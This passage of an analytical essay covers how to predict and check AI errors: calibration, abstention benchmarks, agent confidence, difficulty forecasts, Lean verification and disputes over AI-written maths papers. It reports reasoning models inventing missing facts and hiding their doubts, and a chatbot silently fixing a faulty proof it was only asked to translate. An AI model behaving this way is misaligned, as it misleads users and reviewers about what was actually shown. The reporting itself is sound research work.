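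When a model gives a confidence score, someone still has to choose the threshold for answering. *Honesty over Accuracy* instead trains separate versions of a model for different penalties, up to 20 points for a wrong answer. At that highest penalty, answering is worthwhile only above 95% confidence. The versions are then combined in a cascade, where a question that one declines can go to another. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that a model trained on one penalty has a fixed attitude to risk, whatever its user needs. An earlier attempt to train a single model on thresholds stated in the prompt did not make its behaviour vary with the threshold. The 2026 paper presents a method meant to achieve this without any outside rule for turning confidence into a decision.

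All of these methods require checking during training whether each answer was right. That is easy for arithmetic and trivia but much harder for business advice or a summary of a long report. Even if a model learns to report its uncertainty accurately on questions that are easy to check, that accuracy may not carry over to the harder ones.

### Questions without a good answer

Sometimes a model should decline because the question itself is flawed. In *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), for example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg/kg but does not mention the dog's weight. The benchmark has more than 35,000 such questions from 20 data sets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others are out of date, subjective or missing information. The benchmark counts any suitable reservation as abstention, including a request for the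 dog's weight.

In a test of 20 models, the share of defective questions on which the models abstained ranged from nearly all to almost none, depending on the data set. Model size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The differences between models are somewhat uncertain, because another language model judged whether each response counted as an abstention, and it agreed with human judges only 88% of the time.

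Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they were worse at abstaining even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects reasoning models train on most. When the researchers removed facts needed to solve a mathematics problem, the models often invented the missing facts and carried on. Letting one of the models reason for longer made its answers more accurate but did not improve its abstention, and sometimes made it worse.

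Checkpoints from each training stage of the Tülu 3 models suggest a likely cause. Abstention fell after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a computer could verify as correct. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding definite right answers teaches models to always give definite answers, and Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about benchmarks. The drop also fits the earlier finding that models avoided fewer questions after more instruction training.

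The models' reasoning often showed signs of the problem, with more expressions of doubt than their final answers, which were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have an internal representation of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. If so, part of the remedy is to get existing doubts into the final answer. Adding instructions on when to abstain improved abstention without making the models much more likely to decline questions they should answer.

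Kirichenko and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the newest systems. The kind of failure still matters for the larger argument. Most people would notice that the dog's weight is missing, so a model that doesn't ask for it fails at something people find easy. A difficulty profile based only on answerable questions would not reveal this kind of error.

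### Confidence signals from AI agents

More recent evidence comes from agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They borrowed their approach from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers want machines to fail in foreseeable ways. They measured whether agents behaved the same way each time, coped with small changes, signalled their own failures and avoided serious harm.

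The study used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The tasks have three levels of difficulty, from simple lookups to work that needs several tools. The study also used τ-bench, in which the agent acts as an airline's customer service and can change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent attempted each task five times and rated its own confidence after finishing.

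Rabanser and colleagues scored these ratings for predictability in three ways. For calibration, they grouped tasks by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate. For discrimination, they calculated how often a success had a higher rating than a failure. The third measure, the Brier score, combines the two. An agent can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. If it succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time, its ratings are accurate on average but don't help anyone choose which tasks to check.

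Calibration has improved noticeably in recent agents, and the Claude models did especially well on both τ-bench and GAIA. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones. A confidence threshold works only if discrimination is good, so users of the newest agents could get a fairly accurate estimate of how many GAIA tasks had gone wrong without being able to tell which ones. Calibration and discrimination were both modestly worse at GAIA's harder levels, though this varied a lot between models.

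Some of the agents' apparent overconfidence came from errors in the test. Earlier research had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. An agent that solves such a task with high confidence but is marked wrong will look overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26 tasks, the agents' predictability improved in almost every case, mostly through better calibration. With only 26 tasks, though, small differences between agents on τ-bench may be due to chance.

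Agents also frequently succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed on another. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and some were less consistent. Comparing several attempts could therefore reveal some errors, but it multiplies the compute required and is impractical when the attempts have real effects, such as issuing a refund.

The timing of the ratings is a similar problem. An agent that rates its confidence after changing a booking can alert a supervisor, who then has to undo the mistake. To abstain, it would have to recognise its doubts before acting, which the study did not measure. Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring more reliability from agents that act alone than from assistants whose work a person approves. They note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable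 acting alone.

### How readers judge confidence

A good confidence score is of little use if users never see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read them. The study used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions about school and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o on trivia. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, but not the model's own probabilities, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

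The probabilities separated right from wrong answers with discrimination of 75% for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 78% for GPT-4o, compared with only 59% to 60% for the participants. According to the table above, someone with discrimination of 60% who rejects one right answer in ten will reject fewer than one wrong answer in five. The probabilities contained useful information about the models' errors that the models' explanations did not convey. The participants were also overconfident in the models on the multiple-choice questions.

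A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Answers that began with "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence, and "I am sure" raised it. Longer explanations also raised it, although they did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Each question appeared with every level of certainty across the group, regardless of the model's real confidence. The experiment therefore also tested how people treat a badly calibrated system, and participants largely took its wording at face value.

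Overconfidence can harm users. Suppose a model states 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, and a right answer gains the user one point while a wrong one loses three. A user who trusts the stated confidence expects to gain 0.6 points per answer but loses 0.2 on average. Too many warnings also cause losses, as in the translation experiment by Han and colleagues, where highlights from an automatic checker led people to pay for replacements they did not need.

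Steyvers and colleagues then used their data to simulate a model whose wording reflects its confidence. They kept only the cases in which the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In those cases, participants were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a UC Irvine press release (2025), Steyvers said that developers could train models to give such explanations. The simulation supports this idea, but the researchers did not train a model or show any participant one whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

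Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgement but not their answers, because most of them knew too little about the subjects to find the right answer. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answer, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning helps people who can do the task themselves, look the answer up or pass the question to an expert, but it gives anyone else only a reason not to act on the answer.

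### Forecasting failure from the task

People can also predict failures without asking the system anything, using the 18 scales of demand in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, introduced earlier. A language model rates a question on each scale from 0 to "5 or above" by following written descriptions of the levels. For example, a classic test question asks where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away. It might rate 4 on the scale for reasoning about other people's minds and 0 on the scale for quantitative reasoning.

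The researchers gave all the questions to 15 models and worked out each model's ability on each scale, defined as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In a simplified example with four abilities, a model with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands more of the second ability than the model has. Comparing the levels therefore gives a reason for the failure as well as predicting it.

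To make the forecasts, they trained a separate program for each model on its record of successes and failures. The program estimated the probability of success from a question's ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two programs that used the text of the question, one a Llama model trained for the purpose and the other based on standard numerical representations of the words. The table shows the discrimination of each, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

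| Basis of the forecast | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 83.9% | 81.0% | 74.7% |
| Llama model trained on question text | 84.0% | 78.8% | 69.2% |
| Numerical representations of words | 80.5% | 74.0% | 48.0% |

"Familiar" here means that the questions were new but came from the same tasks as the training questions. On those, the ratings did no better than the trained Llama model, though training took 4 seconds instead of 300 hours on a specialised processor. The ratings did better than the Llama model on new tasks, and their advantage grew when the researchers held back entire benchmarks.

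Microsoft's article *ADeLe* gives the method's accuracy as about 88% on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The similar figure in the March 2025 version of the paper, 88.2%, is the method's discrimination for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, its discrimination was 82.6%. Discrimination differs from accuracy, which is the share of forecasts that turn out right. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would give an accuracy of 71% but a discrimination of only 50%.

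Like human difficulty, the forecasts are available before the system starts work, and a model's overconfidence cannot distort them. They also share some of the appeal of a human-like difficulty profile, because people can understand the scales. Unlike a single measure of human difficulty, the scales can describe a model that is strong on knowledge and weak on social reasoning.

But the forecasts were least reliable for OpenAI's o1, an early example of the reasoning models that have since become dominant. Discrimination for o1 fell from 85.3% on familiar tasks to 71.0% on new benchmarks, a much bigger drop than for GPT-4o. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions and missing combinations of demands in their 63 tasks. They expect a broader collection to fix the problem, which is plausible but untested. Each new model has to answer the question set before anyone can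 forecast its failures, although a much smaller sample gave nearly the same ability profiles. The collection also contains few tasks in which a system has to act and adapt over many steps, so it is unclear how well the forecasts would work for agents.

Calibration declined less than discrimination. The average gap between forecast and actual success rates rose from about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks to only about 4 on new benchmarks. The forecasts could therefore still roughly predict how many answers in a new batch would be wrong, even though they had become much worse at identifying which ones.

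### Errors made with high confidence

The most serious objection to all this is that a system may be most confident where its failures are strangest. Abstention removes the errors made with low confidence. The two errors that remain in the worked example are by definition high-confidence, and they reach the user without warning. A user who has come to rely on the warnings will probably check such answers less than before.

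A well-calibrated model can still make most of its errors on one kind of question. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence and 50 of them are wrong, so it is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level. All 50 errors could fall on 100 questions of one unusual kind, such as those with an irrelevant detail added. The model would then be wrong on half of those questions despite reporting 95% confidence. Its developers could find the problem by measuring calibration separately for each kind of question, but only if they had already thought of that kind.

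Some evidence suggests that such confident errors exist. In the economics exam described earlier, an irrelevant detail hurt performance most on problems that the models had rated easy. *The Hot Mess of AI* found that larger models' errors on easy questions were more systematic, so a user who repeated such a question would probably take the matching wrong answers as confirmation.

Kalai and colleagues add two other sources of error. A question may be unlike most of the training text, and they suggest that "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" could trip up some models for this reason. The training text may also contain a common mistake, which the model then repeats. This second kind of error is quite human, and readers who share the misconception will not notice it. Training a model to fail only on hard tasks would help with the feathers question but probably not with the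 misconception, because people can wrongly think the question it concerns is easy.

Still, the objection is too strong if it means that confidence signals are worthless for surprising errors. The models Steyvers and colleagues tested tended to be less confident when they were wrong, with discrimination of 75% to 78%, and the reasoning models often had doubts that they left out of their answers. Human difficulty is not obviously a better signal. The sloping system described earlier, whose success rate fell steadily from 90% to 30% as tasks got harder, had a concordance of 75%. Human difficulty would therefore be about as useful there for choosing which answers to check as GPT-3.5's own confidence was on the multiple-choice questions. In *SciPredict*, however, people's ratings of difficulty predicted models' accuracy better than the models' own confidence did.

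The worry about new kinds of task is better supported. Forecasts based on task demands were less accurate on new benchmarks, and agents' confidence was a poorer guide to success on GAIA's open-ended tasks than on structured airline customer-service tasks. A company can reduce the risk by testing the model on a sample of its own tasks before choosing a threshold, and by repeating the test whenever the model or the work changes. This does not protect against an attacker, who can search for questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly, as attacks on Go programs showed.

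Combining signals from different sources should catch some errors that each one misses, but with diminishing returns. Suppose the model in the worked example has already declined its 17 doubtful tasks, and a separate forecast flags 55% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Among the 83 remaining answers, the forecast flags about one of the two errors and about eight right answers. The user checks about nine answers to find one error, whereas nearly half of the tasks that the model declined would have been errors. Even this small gain assumes that the two signals fail independently, but a question unlike earlier ones can mislead both the model and a forecast trained on the model's record.

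## Verification that does not rely on judging difficulty

For some tasks, users can check an answer directly instead of relying on a confidence score or forecast, and checking can take far less work than producing the answer. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 is slow by hand, but anyone given the answer 83 and 97 can multiply them in a minute, without knowing how hard the task is or where the system usually fails.

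How much this helps depends on how long each check takes. Imagine 100 jobs that would each take a person 30 minutes, and a system that gets 90 of them right. If each check takes one minute, the person spends 100 minutes checking and 300 minutes redoing the ten failures, which is less than seven hours instead of 50. If each check takes 25 minutes, the total is almost 47 hours, so checking everything saves only about three hours. The person will then want to check only the doubtful answers, which again requires predicting which ones those are.

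Some answers are only partly checkable. It is easy to confirm that a delivery route visits every customer and is 140 kilometres long, but much harder to confirm that no shorter route exists.

### What a check guarantees

| Kind of check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests | The program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and whether the tests describe what the user wanted |
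| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Source checking | The source supports the claim | Whether the source is right, and what the answer left out |
| Independent recomputation | Two separate attempts give the same result | Mistakes that both attempts share |

Each of these methods can confirm an answer to the wrong question. A developer who wants a program to sort a list of names might test only that the output is in alphabetical order, and a program that returns an empty list would pass. A doctor can confirm that a trial found a drug effective without noticing that the trial excluded people as old as the patient being treated. Two people who calculate the cost of a loan separately can catch each other's mistakes, but both will be wrong if they start from the same misprinted interest rate.

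Machine-checked proof gives the strongest guarantee because it covers every case, including those nobody thought to test. The mathematician or AI system writes the proof in a programming language such as Lean, and a checking program accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Epoch AI, which publishes difficult mathematics tests for AI, states that a Lean check establishes that a solution is sound as long as the problem statement was translated into Lean correctly. If the translation contains contradictory assumptions, for example, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

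Such mistakes are common even when experts do the translating. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the results. AI models then found errors in 11 of the 50 translations, which the researchers confirmed and fixed. In another seven cases, the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. In FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, contributors had merged 511 fixes for faulty translations by October 2026.

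### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

These differences matter for the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. An unreleased model wrote most of the text, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI warned that proofs nobody had formally checked might contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof.

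OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae credits outside experts.

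A sign error is a very human mistake that anyone who has done algebra would understand. It still got past whatever checks OpenAI ran before publication, and it spread because manuscripts depend on one another. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 of the families, identifies other results that rely on unverified manuscripts. It also lists well-known claims that the study did not check, including a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relayed an interview in which a number theorist named Kim told the Financial Times that the Hodge result had simplified his own work. But nobody had verified the proof, and he did not know whether anyone understood it.

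Meanwhile, mathematicians checked a far more famous result in about a day. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof. They ran several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They also worked on an inert export of the proof so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

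Judged by human difficulty, the Riemann hypothesis proof should have been the more doubtful of the two results, because generations of mathematicians had failed to find one. But a day of checking settled it, while the Hodge result was still unverified after more than seven weeks. The main difference was the form of the proof.

### Proofs that match the wrong text

A verified Lean proof does not show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the Lean code with the written paper and finds that they do not correspond.

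They first show how this can happen with a school-level example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The chatbot silently corrected the factors and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted even though the original proof was wrong.

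The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes paper are subtler. One written estimate bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the nearest Lean version needs five, so it is a weaker result with a different proof. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Readers can therefore rely on the Lean code for the theorem but not for the four-derivative estimate.

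Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. But their argument is about all possible texts and does not rule out translating any particular paper. Their comparison for this paper is evidence that people, with some help from a chatbot, can find mismatches.

A dispute about the Yang–Mills equations, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, concerns the theorem itself. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that the theory exists in a rigorous mathematical sense, which is part of another prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem and said they were satisfied. They said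 they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, accepts that the Lean code proves something but objects that it is not what the prize requires. It quotes the official problem statement, which rules out this weak kind of existence unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory. A proof checker cannot settle that objection, because it is about what people were asking for. The later assessments from the same physicists may not settle it either, since they mainly compare the code with the written claims, according to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*.

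People can also want to understand why a theorem is true. Kim's comments about the Hodge proof were about understanding, and Alpöge wrote that he was presenting his argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. A computer-checked proof may be enough for an engineer who only needs the result, but it offers little to a mathematician who wants to know why the result holds.

### When there is too much to review

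Most answers from AI systems do not come with a Lean proof, so somebody has to read them. One obstacle is the number of answers. If the 42% figure also holds for families of results, about 215 of OpenAI's 372 families have no formal proof. At two weeks of expert time each, an invented but reasonable figure, checking them would take one person more than eight years. The work also needs specialists in different fields. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of the manuscripts was formally verified.

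Companies that use AI to write software face the same problem. Suppose a team's programmers submit 20 changes a week and its reviewers have time for 25. If AI tools double the output to 40, either the backlog grows by 15 changes a week or the reviewers spend about 38% less time on each change. The tools may write better code than the programmers did, but the extra speed is worth much less if nobody can confirm that the code is better.

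Experts also struggle to judge a single proof. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper about a family of open language models, notes that the mistakes that matter are things like an invalid step or a known result applied where its conditions do not hold, and rarely typos. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians tested AI systems on ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, and that two survived expert review. OpenAI then tried the problems with a newer model and, after consulting experts, thought six of its solutions were probably right. Other mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six.

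Readers without expertise are worse off. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study often accepted wrong answers to questions much simpler than these.

### Explanations and answers made for checking

Asking a system to explain its answer helps a reader catch errors only if the explanation makes the answer easier to check. If the system says that a number's factors are 83 and 97, the reader can multiply them, and adding "I used a reliable factoring method" gives the reader nothing more to check. For a medical recommendation, a useful explanation might give the blood test result and the line of the guideline that applies to it, so that the reader can look both up. A fluent account of the reasoning may only make the answer more convincing, as the longer explanations did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

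Many of OpenAI's manuscripts explain too little for the reader. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among those solved but could not follow the paper. He said he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. Quality varies, and Infobae quotes another mathematician who found that the papers he read cited other people's work better.

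Developers could train models to write answers that are easy to check. One way is to reward a model when its answer is right and a weaker model, the checker, can tell that it is. But a checker that is easy to fool would teach the model to be persuasive, so developers would also have to train the checker on convincing wrong answers, perhaps from a second model rewarded for deceiving it. People would then have to confirm that answers the checker can follow are easier for humans to follow too. Writing out extra steps could also make answers less accurate or too long to read.

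Formal proof avoids the problem of persuasion, since good prose has no effect on whether Lean accepts a step. Formal proofs are also becoming easier to produce. The researchers who translated the 50 *Annals* theorems invited others to prove the formal versions, and by 2 October 2026 the best system, Axiom Prover, had proved 40 of them. If that ability carries over to new results, developers could publish far more of them with formal proofs. According to Infobae, Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. OpenAI came closer to this in an earlier, much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which it helped formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

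Even a complete set of formal proofs would not verify OpenAI's claim that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to a single AI agent, because a proof can be correct however the model found it. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland recommends treating this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

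### AI systems as reviewers

If people cannot read everything, AI systems might read it for them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) introduces OSVerify, which uses language models to look for mistakes in mathematical papers. Its developers ran it on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem, and report that it found a nontrivial mistake in every one. OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision. It is unclear whether all 11 preprints belong to the October release.

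*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also describes a failure of AI review. The mathematician Nie had an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checking, with two versions of Claude and with OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, found no error in an early draft. OSVerify then found one and suggested repairs for the three places it affected.

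Independent checks should rarely all fail like this. Even if each round had a 70% chance of missing the error, twelve independent rounds would all miss it only about 1.4% of the time. The error may have been unusually well hidden. If each round had a 95% chance of missing it, twelve independent rounds would all miss it 54% of the time. Or the models' errors may have been highly correlated, so the later rounds added little.

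In this case, OSVerify used GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, which had missed the error. What reviewers overlook may therefore depend as much on how people organise the review as on the model's ability. But this is only one case, and people seldom report when a twelfth check finds nothing because there is no error. Users would also need to know how often such a tool raises false alarms.

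The results on the *Annals* theorems are further evidence that AI systems share weaknesses. The five systems in the published table together proved 40 of the 50 theorems, the same number that Axiom Prover proved alone. One of the others, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, proved 34. If its failures had been unrelated to Axiom Prover's, it should have proved about seven of the ten theorems that Axiom Prover missed, but it proved none of them. These shared failures did no harm, because a system that cannot find a proof that Lean accepts has nothing to submit. But when AI systems review ordinary writing and all miss the same error, their reviews look the same as if the writing were correct.

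Using models from different developers should help somewhat, though the twelve rounds already included two companies' models. Combining different kinds of checks is more dependable, because an error would have to get past checks that fail for different reasons. For example, a Lean proof could verify the theorem, a person could read the formal statement, and an AI reviewer could check the written argument.

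### Tasks without a cheap check

Much of what people want from AI cannot be checked the way Lean checks a proof. Someone who asks whether to leave a job, or which market a company should enter, cannot test the advice before acting on it. They may not learn much afterwards either, because they see only how the chosen option turned out, and one outcome does not reliably show whether the decision was good. Telling apart advice that works 60% of the time and advice that works 50% of the time would take nearly 400 comparable decisions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and most people and companies will never make that many comparable decisions about jobs or markets.

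Users can still check parts of such advice. In a business plan, for example, they can look up the prices, sales figures and legal claims and redo the calculations. This can expose a bad plan, but a plan with no factual errors can still be a bad idea. People most want help with the judgements that remain, such as how competitors will react or whether they will be happier in another city.

Predictable errors would be more valuable for advice than for mathematics or programming, since a user who cannot check an answer has to decide some other way whether to trust it. But difficulty labels are also scarcest for advice, because nobody has a reliable count of how many people choose the wrong strategy. Without one, developers could not train a model to make its mistakes where people do, or find out whether they had succeeded. They could train on tasks with known answers and hope that the pattern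 carries over to advice, but they could not confirm that it had, because they could not check the advice either.
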